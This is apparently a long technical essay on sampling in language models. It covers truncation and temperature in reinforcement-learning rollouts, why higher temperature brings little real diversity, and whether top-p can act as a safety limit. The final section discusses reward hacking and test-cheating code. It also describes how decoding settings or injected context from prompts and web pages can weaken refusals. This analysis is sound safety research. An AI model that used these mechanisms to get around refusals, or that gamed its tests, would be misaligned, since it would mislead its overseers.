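The paper's theoretical reason concerns the distance between the sampler and the model, which training must keep small. It measures this distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Total variation also equals half the average of |π/μ − 1| over tokens drawn from the sampler, but only if the sampler can draw every token the model can. In the three-token example, the true distance is 0.10, but this formula gives 0.05 because it misses C. The formula holds with top-p at 1 and top-k off. The paper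 gives the rollout temperature as 0.95 in one place and 1.0 in others, but every token remains possible at either value.

Yang and colleagues did not compare the two remedies, but Wang and colleagues ran a test that comes close, on a 9-billion-parameter model that started at 78.7 percent accuracy. After ten more training steps, the model scored 75.3 percent with truncated rollouts and no correction, 84.2 percent with the cutoff also applied in the learner, and 84.0 percent with no cutoff. It had already trained for 20 steps with the uncorrected method, so some of the gain was probably recovery. Ten steps are also too few to show whether access to unlikely tokens matters in a long run.

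With no cutoff, a group of eight rollouts that reach this step has a 57 percent chance of sampling C at least once, and training can then reward it. If training replays the mask instead, the update leaves C's logit alone. Training then improves the truncated model, and running it later without a cutoff brings back tokens that training never sampled.

Most public recipes that disclose their sampling settings sample from the whole vocabulary. Wang and colleagues surveyed 105 reports and recipes, 55 of which disclose how they sampled rollouts. Of these, 46 used no cutoff and the same temperature for sampling and learning, two truncated and corrected for it, five truncated without correction, and two used a temperature that the learner didn't apply. The other 50, including most reports on large models, omit this information, so the survey provides little evidence about leading laboratories. Some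 cutoffs may also be accidental. From the code of one training framework, Wang and colleagues infer that it leaves top-k unset, so the serving software uses the model's default, which is 20 for Qwen3.

### Widening the cutoff during training

Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a cutoff should stay fixed or widen as the model learns. A narrow cutoff may save tokens early in training by avoiding hopeless attempts, but it may block useful alternatives later. They varied only top-k, keeping temperature at 1 and top-p off. One schedule started at k = 10, moved to 20 after 50 million generated tokens and removed the cutoff after 100 million.

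They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,323 programming problems, each of which it had solved at most twice in five tries before training. Each update used 64 problems with eight rollouts each. The table shows accuracy on 300 other problems after 150 million tokens.

| Cutoff on rollouts | Average accuracy | The three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 21.0%, 16.0%, 18.1% |
| k = 10 | 21.5% | 23.2%, 22.8%, 18.5% |
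| k = 20 | 23.4% | 21.9%, 23.8%, 24.3% |
| k = 10, then 20, then none | 23.3% | 25.3%, 24.1%, 20.5% |

Every run with k = 20 beat every run without a cutoff. Answers averaged more than 8,000 tokens, so even a tiny chance at each step of sampling a token that ruins the answer adds up, which may be why sampling without a cutoff did worst. The evaluation also used k = 20, the same setting one group had trained with.

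The schedule beat its matched k = 10 run in all three pairs, by 1.8 points on average, but it did no better than a fixed k = 20. In a follow-up, runs that switched straight from k = 10 to no cutoff at 100 million tokens had the highest average, 24.2 percent against 23.0 for staying at 10, though they beat k = 10 in only two of three cases. On a separate set of 300 test problems, one scheduled run and one k = 10 run both scored 23.87 percent.

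Li and colleagues also checked whether wider sampling produced more groups with both passes and failures, the only groups the model learns from. Their share rose slightly, from 52.3 percent with k = 10 to 54.4 percent with the late switch to no cutoff. But answers grew longer, so the number of such groups per million tokens fell from 8.1 to 7.5.

Their learner applied no cutoff and used importance weights capped at 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this capping "truncated importance sampling", although it doesn't truncate the vocabulary. According to Wang and colleagues' analysis, such weights don't remove the drift, so the top-k runs combine the effects of the cutoff and the mismatch. The accuracy figures are also estimates, because Li and colleagues sometimes tested a model at points more than 100 million tokens apart. The results suggest that removing the cutoff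 from the start can reduce a small model's accuracy, but they don't show when to widen it.

### Temperature during training

A higher rollout temperature produces more unlikely tokens that training can reward. It doesn't make any token impossible, so exact importance weights can correct for it. Without a correction, the effect depends on the average advantage. Wang and colleagues sampled at T = 1.2 but trained as if the samples came from T = 1. In all three repetitions, entropy rose when they left over-length answers out of the update and fell when they counted them as failures. With a cutoff, the pattern was reversed. Raising the temperature to increase exploration could therefore reduce it if training doesn't correct for the change.

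A one-time increase in entropy may not last either. Wang and colleagues divided the model's logits by 1.2 before training, which raised entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 nats. With unrestricted rollouts, entropy fell back to about 0.30 after 50 steps, while accuracy rose from about 42 percent to between 64 and 68 percent. With truncated rollouts and no cutoff in the learner, entropy kept rising and passed 1.0 nat by step 28, even though the advantages averaged zero over tokens.

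Temperature can also change within a single answer. Yang's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, proposes starting each rollout at a high temperature and lowering it as the text grows, for example from 1.2 to 0.1, because a model's entropy tends to shrink as an answer proceeds. In an experiment that branched answers at different points and took a majority vote, early branching gave higher accuracy than late branching. Yang reports that the schedule improves training with several algorithms, but notes that changing the sampler creates a mismatch that needs correcting.

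### How clipping holds back unlikely tokens

An unlikely token may stay rare even after it is sampled and rewarded. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm, limits each update according to the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when it was sampled. PPO typically stops pushing the probability further once this ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO's limit on the probability ratio restricts a language model's unlikely tokens too much and its likely ones too little. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the allowed range, although the change moves only about 1 percent of the probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 percent, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the range. If each round of training stopped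 exactly at the limit of 1.2, the first token would need about 26 rounds to reach 0.01, and it would have to appear in the rollouts each time.

Qi and colleagues consider low-probability tokens important for exploration, and they cite earlier work which found that tokens that matter for reasoning often start out improbable. Their replacement for ratio clipping limits how much probability an update can move. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested a version with a limit of 0.001, which lets a token at 0.0001 reach 0.0011 in one round, eleven times its starting value. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its best checkpoint scored 34.0 percent, against 31.3 for a standard method with ratio clipping. When the rollout program received new weights only every eight updates, the scores were 32.7 and 30.2. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the advantage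 is plausible but not firmly established.

### A cutoff that moves with the model

Top-k, top-p and min-p all depend on the current model's probabilities, so training changes which tokens they allow. Suppose training moves the three-token example to 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01. Top-p at 0.9 now keeps only A, and B, which used to appear in a third of the rollouts, can no longer be sampled or rewarded at that step. If training moves the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, top-p keeps all three tokens, including the one it used to exclude.

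Tokens that truncation excludes tend to stay excluded when the learner applies the same mask as the sampler. If the mask leaves only one token, the sampler and the learner both give it a probability of 1, and the update from that position is zero. This happened at 60 percent of positions in the 9-billion-parameter model's rollouts, where one token alone exceeded the top-p threshold of 0.95. Updates from other positions can still change the probabilities at these positions, because all positions share the same weights.

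*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an early method with an explicit moving cutoff. During training, the model can choose only from the top-p tokens of a copy of itself, which is refreshed at regular intervals. The allowed tokens stay close to what the model wrote recently, but each refresh updates them to reflect the model's latest training.

The failed runs of Wang and colleagues show that a model's output distribution can change a lot in training even with a cutoff active at every step. Their sampler never chose among more than 20 tokens at a time, yet the model's entropy ended between 4.4 and 5.5 nats, and an even choice among about 80 tokens has an entropy of 4.4 nats. When they left over-length answers out of the updates, entropy fell to 0.07 nats with the same cutoff.

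After training, sampling with a top-p of 0.95 draws from what the trained model now makes likely, which may be far from what the model wrote before training and from what people write. A penalty for distance from a fixed reference model works differently because the reference stays the same as the model changes.

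## Why higher temperature often fails to bring different ideas

Two samples can differ in almost every word and still express the same idea. A program that asks for a hundred business plans gains little if 98 describe the same delivery app. When a question has no known answer to check against, researchers measure how varied the samples are, and the result depends on whether they compare wording or content.

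If each text expresses exactly one idea, the entropy of the texts splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(idea) + H(text | idea)

The entropy of a model's output is the entropy of its choice of idea plus the entropy of the wording given that idea. Suppose a model proposes one idea 98 percent of the time and two others 1 percent each, which gives 0.11 nats. If it describes each idea in 100 tokens with 0.5 nats of entropy per token, the wording adds 50 nats. The choice of idea then accounts for about 0.2 percent of the total, so a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution at every token, mostly varies the wording.

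### How post-training narrows the choice

A common kind of post-training rewards a model for answers that people prefer and penalises it for straying from a reference model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the distribution that such training aims at:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model proposes ideas A and B equally often, and raters slightly prefer A, giving it one more point of reward. With β = 0.2, A becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as B, and B's share of the samples falls from 50 percent to 0.7 percent.

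Raters may also favour answers that were already common. Skobelev and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that raters tend to prefer answers that base models consider more probable, even among equally correct ones. The formula alone doesn't prove that a model's outputs will become less varied, since that depends on the reward and the reference.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one model through its post-training. She asked models to answer as real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, including nationality, religion and trust in others, and asked for a number on the question's scale. The test had 10,000 respondent-question pairs, from six questions and twelve countries. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's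 answers by that of the real answers, so a value of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as people's.

| Model, at T = 0 | Spread relative to people | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After training on example replies | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferences | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |
| Preference-trained version, further trained on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9% |

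The first stage of post-training halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than a point. Part of the drop in spread may come from the prompt, because the base model has no chat format and received the same material as plain text to complete. The base model also varied too much, and its wrong answers were further from the truth than those of the post-trained versions.

The narrowing was worst on a question that asked, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. The model trained on survey answers gave 1, the socially approved answer, for all 1,544 respondents, whereas the real answers from Kenya varied and averaged 3.44.

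Not every post-trained model is too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers from the same model agree, relative to two people from the same demographic group. On three opinion surveys, answers from three of the four small chat models agreed 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human rate, at 0.99 to 1.10 times.

On programming problems, two Qwen models' programs were more varied in structure than accepted human solutions. This result is weaker than it looks, because the measure covers only valid Python, which made up just 13.5 percent of the larger model's outputs. In earlier work reviewed in the same paper, preference training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

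### When the second choice is almost impossible

A model may be unsure about wording at many steps, but one or two steps where it is nearly certain may settle the idea. Suppose the logits of two tokens that lead to different wordings differ by 1, and the logits of two tokens that lead to different ideas differ by 16. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the less likely wording's probability from 27 to 38 percent, and the less likely idea's from one in 8.9 million to one in 3,000. Despite that large relative gain, the idea is still too rare for a search of a few hundred samples, and a temperature of 2 is high enough to ruin many models' text.

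*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports logit gaps of that size in models instructed to answer at random with given probabilities. For two answers meant to appear 70 and 30 percent of the time, the gap was 14.75 instead of the correct 0.85. By the softmax formula, the less likely answer would appear about once in 2.5 million draws at T = 1 and once in 1,600 at T = 2. Without the instruction the gap was 6.50, so stating the probabilities made the output less random.

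In another case, with five possible answers, the top two should have had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, but their logits differed by more than 16. Restoring the right ratio between them would take a temperature of at least 56, and the service the researchers used allows no more than 2. Telling the model not to give its most likely answer didn't spread the probability either; most of it moved to a different answer.

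### Two tests of higher temperature

Ziaei tested whether temperature could restore the lost spread in two models trained on survey answers. She collected 10,000 answers from each model at each of four temperatures.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, spread relative to people | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Answers changed from T = 0 | – | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
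| 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, spread relative to people | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Answers changed from T = 0 | – | 3.8% | 5.0% | 7.1% |

Some of these changes are noise, since repeating the T = 0 run on the Qwen model changed 1.3 percent of its answers. At T = 1 the sampler draws from the model's own probabilities, so the 3.7 percent implies that Tulu gave its first choice a probability of about 96 percent on average. Sampling therefore produces few different answers because the model's probabilities are already concentrated on its first choice.

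Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1, top-p or min-p. Each answer is a single number, so a higher temperature might have widened the spread. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, T = 2 raises the second to 0.17. But the extra variety might not resemble the real disagreement, because raising the temperature doesn't use any data on what people answered.

The second test went up to T = 2 but measured conversations instead of independent answers. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 200 rounds without a set topic, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2. They ran each setting three times on each of four models. They measured variety in wording by counting distinct words, and variety in content by turning each stretch of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that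 represents a text's meaning, and calculating how far apart the embeddings were.

| | Phi-4, T = 0 | Phi-4, T = 2 | GPT-4-mini, T = 0 | GPT-4-mini, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words, relative to T = 0 | 1 | about 36 | 1 | about 21 |
| Distance from the start of the same conversation | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Distance between separate conversations | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

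At T = 2, vocabulary grew enormously while the measured variety of content fell almost to zero, probably because text at that temperature is mostly nonsense, and long stretches of nonsense have similar embeddings. A growing vocabulary can therefore be a very misleading sign of new ideas, but this result is weak evidence about milder settings. Kong and colleagues describe the effect of temperature over the whole range as non-monotonic, so a middle setting may do better than either extreme. But no temperature gave a statistically significant gain in variety of content over their default of 0.9.

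Other changes had similar effects. A decoding rule that steers a model away from what it has already written increased Llama 3 8B's vocabulary, but the conversations became more alike. Reinforcement learning for variety made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one degenerated into its own repeated gibberish. In these closed conversations, each model kept reading its own and its partners' output. Kong and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off when one copy of a model talked to itself. A search that draws each sample from a fresh prompt avoids this feedback, so it may keep more variety.

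### What temperature can and cannot rearrange

Skobelev and colleagues prove how far temperature can go when it acts on whole texts. Raising a probability to the power 1/T keeps zero at zero and keeps every positive number positive, so the support is the same at every temperature. They measure variety by the effective number of texts:

N = 1 / Σ_y q(y)²

If S texts are equally likely, N equals S. As T approaches zero, N approaches the number of texts tied for most probable, which is usually one. As T grows, N rises towards S, the number of texts in the support, so no temperature can reach the real variety if it is greater than S.

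Even when some temperature gives the right amount of variety, it may be variety of the wrong kind. Skobelev and colleagues give an example with six outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Target | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

At T = 1.5, the model's effective number of outcomes is about 4, which matches the target. But outcomes 5 and 6, which make up 55 percent of the target, get only 12 percent of the model's samples. Temperature never changes how the outcomes rank by probability, so outcome 6 stays the rarest at every setting.

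A softmax model without a cutoff gives some probability to every text up to the maximum length, so sampling can reach almost any answer. Answers missing from its samples are rare, not impossible, and the pass@K formula gives the chance of finding at least one of them in K samples.

Suppose a model gives its usual answer a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 other texts 0.0001 each. One of the 1,000 is a good new idea and the rest are useless. At T = 1, a thousand samples have a 10 percent chance of including the good idea. At T = 2, applied to whole texts, the idea's probability rises about ninefold, and the chance that a thousand samples include it rises to 60 percent. But 91 percent of the samples are now useless, and the good idea is still no more likely than any of the other 999. However high the temperature, its probability can't exceed 1 in 1,001. With a million useless texts instead of 999,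 the limit would be about one in a million.

A program can tolerate many useless samples if its checker is reliable and takes little compute, but a program that searches for new ideas usually has a weaker checker, so useless samples hurt it more.

In practice, samplers apply temperature one token at a time, so raising it can make whole texts less varied, as in a toy example from Mattei and Loureiro.

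### Asking for a list

When a model samples answers independently, it generates each one without the others in its context, so it can't deliberately avoid repeats. If it writes several answers in one reply, the earlier answers are in the context for each new one. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, also has the model write a probability for each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A program then draws one joke using those probabilities, so the random choice happens outside the model.

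*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this with asking for all the answers. The table gives coverage scores on a set of simple questions when models could list up to 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Ask for all answers with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Ask for all answers, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
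| Original verbalized sampling, in the system prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

A system prompt holds standing instructions that come before the user's message. Stated probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but the plain request in the user's message beat the original verbalized sampling prompt on both models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the list. The comparison doesn't include repeated sampling at a high temperature, so it doesn't show whether these prompts work better than raising the temperature.

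Ziaei tried the idea on GPT-4o with the question about wife-beating, which the model had also answered the same way for everyone. Asking for a distribution of answers and sampling from it restored the spread, but exact matches fell by 12 points. The new spread could still be correct despite a loss of that size. If 80 percent of people answer 1 and 20 percent answer 2, always guessing 1 is right 80 percent of the time, while guessing in the correct proportions is right only 68 percent.

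### Changing the reasoning before the answer

A sampler can also vary what the model writes before it answers. AlphaCode's random topic tags did this through the prompt. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, did it by changing the language a model reasons in. They began the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into one of 14 languages, and had it give its final answer in English. They drew 15 samples at T = 0.6 for each of 100 open-ended questions, and a small classifier judged which answers were really different.

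| Model | Distinct answers, reasoning in English | Distinct answers, average of 14 other languages | Quality, English | Quality, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 95.8 | 93.6 |

For Qwen3-8B, that means 5.4 distinct answers out of 15 instead of 4.3, while quality, which GPT-4o-mini rated out of 100, fell by one point. The gain was generally larger for languages whose internal activations were further from those for English. Taking one sample from each of the 15 languages increased variety further, and its advantage grew with the number of samples. In tests of cultural knowledge and values, mixing languages also gave broader coverage than reasoning in English at a high temperature or explicitly asking for diverse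 answers.

### Changing the model

Base models can supply variety, but they are harder to direct. The one in Ziaei's comparison had twice the spread of its post-trained versions and almost the same share of exact matches, but it spread its answers too widely. An easier option is to add a second model. Ziaei sent 5 percent of the questions to a small Qwen model without survey training and the rest to the survey-trained Tulu model. On 8,005 questions that she hadn't used to choose the 5 percent, spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and exact matches fell from 58.3 to 57.0 percent. Raising Tulu's temperature from 0 to 1 had increased spread by only 0.01. For Nigeria, Tulu alone had kept 13 percent of the real spread, and the mixture reached only 36 percent.

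Further training can repair the distribution when there are examples that show the wanted variety. Skobelev and colleagues trained their four chat models on real survey answers, and beyond about 3,000 examples every model's typical rate of agreement came within 10 percent of the human rate. Smaller amounts could do harm. Qwen3.5-2B started near the human rate, but at one point its answers agreed with each other 2.2 times as often as people's did. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand, so that reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming has more varied rollouts to learn from.

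None of these substitutes requires a change in temperature or a looser cutoff, so the decoding settings are a poor guide to how much a search covers. They are also an incomplete guide to how close the search stays to the model's usual outputs. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the distribution being sampled, but thinking in a different language, asking for a list or using a second model changes that distribution even when temperature and top-p stay the same.

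## Whether truncation can serve as a safety limit

Truncation makes some texts impossible, but this is not enough to make it a safety limit, because it also raises the probability of the texts it leaves possible. For long texts, the increase can be enormous.

### How much top-p can raise a text's probability

At each step, top-p keeps tokens whose total probability S is at least p. Rescaling then multiplies each kept token's probability by 1/S, which is at most 1/p. In the eight-token example, top-p at 0.9 kept five tokens with a total probability of 0.94, so each became 1.06 times as likely. The maximum at that setting is 1.11 times.

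Over a text of L tokens the factors multiply:

P_top-p(x) = P(x) / (S_1 × S_2 × … × S_L) ≤ P(x) / p^L

The table shows the largest possible increase for several settings.

| Top-p setting | Text of 100 tokens | Text of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.99 | 2.7 times | 23,000 times |
| 0.95 | 169 times | 2 × 10²² times |
| 0.9 | 38,000 times | 6 × 10⁴⁵ times |

These factors are large because a cutoff that removes little probability at each step can exclude most of the texts that plain sampling would produce. With p = 0.95, plain sampling may stay inside the cutoff for all 100 steps of a text as little as 0.6 percent of the time. Top-p then spreads the other 99.4 percent of the probability over the texts that remain. The actual increase is usually smaller than the maximum. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-p at 0.95 kept 96 percent of the probability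 on average. If every step kept that much, a 100-token text inside the cutoff would become 59 times as likely.

In the worst case, top-p at 0.95 can raise the probability of a 100-token text by a factor of 169, which is also the limit for choosing the best of 169 samples. For 1,000 tokens, the limit is too loose to be useful, because it would allow a class of texts with a combined probability of one in a trillion to become certain.

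A stricter cutoff excludes more texts but allows a larger increase in the probability of the rest. Greedy decoding is the strictest cutoff, since it keeps only one token at every step. It can turn a text that plain sampling would write once in 10³⁰ draws into the only possible output.

S is never more than 1, so top-p also never makes a surviving token less likely. It therefore makes any text, including a harmful one, either impossible or at least as likely as it was under plain sampling.

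Top-k and min-p have much weaker guarantees than top-p on how much truncation can raise a token's probability. If 50,000 tokens are equally likely, top-k with k = 50 makes each token it keeps 1,000 times as likely in a single step. Min-p with m = 0.1 can raise a probability even more. If the leading token has a probability of 0.0002 and all the others fall just short of a tenth of that, min-p keeps only the leading token and makes it 5,000 times as likely. Real distributions are rarely so flat, but neither rule prevents such increases.

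### Why heat has no such limit

Plain sampling at T = 1 raises no text's probability, because it draws from the model's own distribution. Above T = 1, the increase for a single token is

p_T(i) / p(i) = p(i)^(1/T − 1) / c

where c is the sum that rescales the tempered probabilities at that step. The exponent is negative, so the factor grows without limit as the original probability shrinks. The table shows the factor for an unlikely token when one leading token has nearly all the remaining probability.

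| Original probability | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3 times | 10 times | 31 times |
| One in a million | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| One in a billion | 32 times | 1,000 times | 32,000 times |

Top-p at 0.95 and T = 1 would remove all three of these tokens. But if the software applies temperature before top-p, raising the temperature flattens the distribution that the cutoff is computed from, so top-p can keep less likely tokens.

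Neither high temperature nor truncation therefore supplies the kind of density limit that would support the anchoring argument for long texts.

### A rule built to restrain optimisation

The quantilizer is a useful comparison because Jessica Taylor designed it to limit the damage a powerful optimiser can do. Taylor was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Her abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) imagines an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The agent's score leaves out something its operators care about, so the score protects them less as the agent optimises harder.

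A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution D by a utility score, takes the top fraction q and draws from that fraction in proportion to D. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If the unmeasured cost of an action is never negative, this limits the average cost too:

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under D) / q

Suppose D describes what trusted people would do, and their actions cause an average of $10 of damage that the score doesn't count. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then causes at most $100 of such damage on average, however inaccurate the score is. With q = 0.01, the limit is $1,000. Lowering q favors higher-scoring actions but weakens the guarantee.

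Top-p is nearly a quantilizer with q = p, applied separately at each token, that uses the model's own probability as its utility score. (A quantilizer would keep only part of the last token's weight, while top-p keeps all of it.) A quantilizer can raise the average cost by a factor of at most 1/q, but applying top-p at every token compounds that factor. If the average cost of a 100-token text is $10 without truncation, a quantilizer that ranks whole texts with q = 0.95 would raise it to at most $10.53, while top-p at 0.95 could raise it to about $1,690.

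| Method | What it ranks | Ranked by | Largest increase in a text's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, T = 1 | Nothing | – | None |
| Top-p | Single tokens | The model's probability | 1/p for every token |
| Best-of-n | Whole texts | A scorer | n |
| Quantilizer over texts | Whole texts | A scorer | 1/q |

A program can approximate the quantilizer with ordinary samples. It draws 100 texts, scores them and returns a random one from the top ten. An output with probability r appears 100 × r times on average among the draws, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the output becomes at most ten times as likely as in ordinary sampling. Best-of-100 takes the same amount of computation but can make an output up to 100 times as likely.

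These two methods can be combined with a cutoff, and the limits then multiply. Sampling 100-token texts with top-p at 0.95 and keeping the best of 100 could make one of those texts up to 16,900 times as likely as plain sampling does.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the quantilizer's guarantee holds. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated reward in a way the designer didn't want, as when a boat-racing agent circled endlessly to collect the same bonus. The guarantee requires the trusted demonstrations to do little unmeasured harm on average, and it requires a ceiling on unmeasured benefits. Without that ceiling, a few wonderful outcomes in the demonstrations could offset many terrible ones in the average. Only copying the demonstrations then has any guarantee, unless losses are limited. If they are, the best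 guarantee comes from either plain copying or full optimisation.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control problems and games. One agent had to drive a car out of a valley, but its stated reward was for being far to the right. Another had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning. The third played video pinball, where trapping the ball between two bumpers earned unintended points. In all three, conventional reinforcement learning scored well on the stated reward and badly on the true one.

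The quantilizers beat the conventional agents every time, but they didn't consistently beat imitation of the human players. At hopping, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while those with a larger q did little better than imitation. In the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is generous. Training may explain part of the shortfall, since each quantilizer was a network that learned from a limited set of recorded games and only approximated the ideal rule.

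Even a method with the right kind of limit gives only modest practical gains, and its guarantee is only as good as the distribution it starts from. In a language model, that is the model's own distribution, including any flaws from training.

### Ranking by probability instead of harm

A cutoff reduces harm only if it removes a larger share of harmful texts than of harmless ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 texts from plain sampling is harmful and a cutoff excludes 98 percent of all texts. For simplicity, suppose it raises the probability of every remaining text by the same factor.

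| Share of harmful texts excluded | Harmful texts after the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 98% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 400 |

In the last row, the cutoff excludes nearly all the harmful texts but makes harmful outputs two and a half times as common. Whether a real cutoff helps therefore depends on whether harmful texts contain more unlikely tokens than other texts do.

Truncation can probably limit some kinds of harm. Gibberish is full of unlikely tokens, and it can be dangerous when a model controls software, because one stray token can turn a valid command into a different one. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lowered its default top-p in May 2025, its *Release Notes* listed better answers and fewer tool errors as the aims.

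A cutoff can also stop a rare accident completely, which matters to a company that serves very many requests. Suppose at one step in each request, the model gives a sensible command a probability of 0.999 and a destructive one a probability of one in a million. Plain sampling would issue the destructive command about 100 times in 100 million requests. Top-p at 0.99 would never issue it at that step. This is the best case for truncation as a safety measure, and it has almost no downside.

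Truncation only protects against accidents, meaning harmful tokens to which the model assigns very low probability in that context. A fraudulent email has to be fluent to persuade its reader, so nearly all its words are likely. A program that cheats its tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers consists of ordinary code. In the football boots example, the wrong price had a probability of 0.32, far above any usual cutoff. Harmful answers can rank just as high, since tokens are ranked by how likely they are to come next, regardless of their consequences.

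Truncation makes the more likely response even more likely, so it can remove the safe option. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.96 and starts to comply with probability 0.04, top-p at 0.95 makes refusal certain. If the probabilities are reversed, the same setting makes refusal impossible, although plain sampling would have refused one time in 25. Changing the decoding settings can also weaken a model's refusals.

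A token's probability depends on the context. A token with a probability of one in a million after one prompt may have a probability of 0.6 after another, and top-p at 0.95 then keeps it. Anyone who writes the prompt, or a web page or document that an agent reads, can therefore bring a text within the cutoff without changing the settings.

An agent's own history has the same effect, because everything it has written becomes context for the next step. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. If bad behaviour follows the same pattern, one questionable action will make the next more likely. As an invented example, suppose the probability of deleting a log file starts at 0.002 and rises to 0.3 once the agent has changed another file without permission. A cutoff that removes the action at 0.002 no longer removes it at 0.3. A rule that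 uses only the current probabilities can't take into account what they were before the history went wrong.

Search makes a model more likely to reach unusual outputs despite truncation. A tree search keeps high-scoring partial texts, so it will continue from an unusual step if that step scores well, which makes different tokens probable afterward. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities themselves, so the tokens that pass the cutoff change too.

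The arithmetic does not show how often a particular model produces harmful text at each setting. To find out, a laboratory would have to hold the prompts fixed, vary temperature and top-p separately, and count refusals, rare bad outputs and attempts to game the scorer. For an output with a rate of one in a million, it would need about 3 million samples at each setting to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the output at least once.

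A model that looks safe when tested on a few samples at a given cutoff may behave differently when a program keeps the best of 10,000. *Embedded Agency* divides the ways a measure can stop tracking its goal into four kinds, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. The last kind involves an adversary that exploits the measure, and an adversary that arises from the system's own optimisation won't appear until that optimisation is strong enough.

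*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that limited optimisation is expected to reduce performance because it restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly. Truncation has the same weakness, since it removes unlikely tokens whether the model is writing a proof, a poem or an attack on a server. The paper also describes limiting the planning horizon, where training ignores outcomes beyond a set distance into the future and so gives the agent no reason to develop schemes whose benefits come later. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which combining this training with feedback on whether each step deserves approval avoided multi-step reward hacking, including in a programming task. Limiting the planning horizon targets a particular kind of bad plan, which a sampler's cutoff can't do.

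### Who holds the dial

A cutoff could work as a safety limit only if the people it constrains couldn't change it. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights chooses the sampling software and its settings, so they can change a default such as Qwen3's top-k of 20. Developers can't attach a sampling rule to the weights, whereas they can train the model to refuse certain requests, though that training may not survive.

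A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix the decoding settings, and the largest vendors have moved toward doing so. The table lists Anthropic's changes from its 2025 notes and its *Claude Platform release notes* for 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The default temperature for new prompts in the developer console rises from 0 to 1, matching the default for programs |
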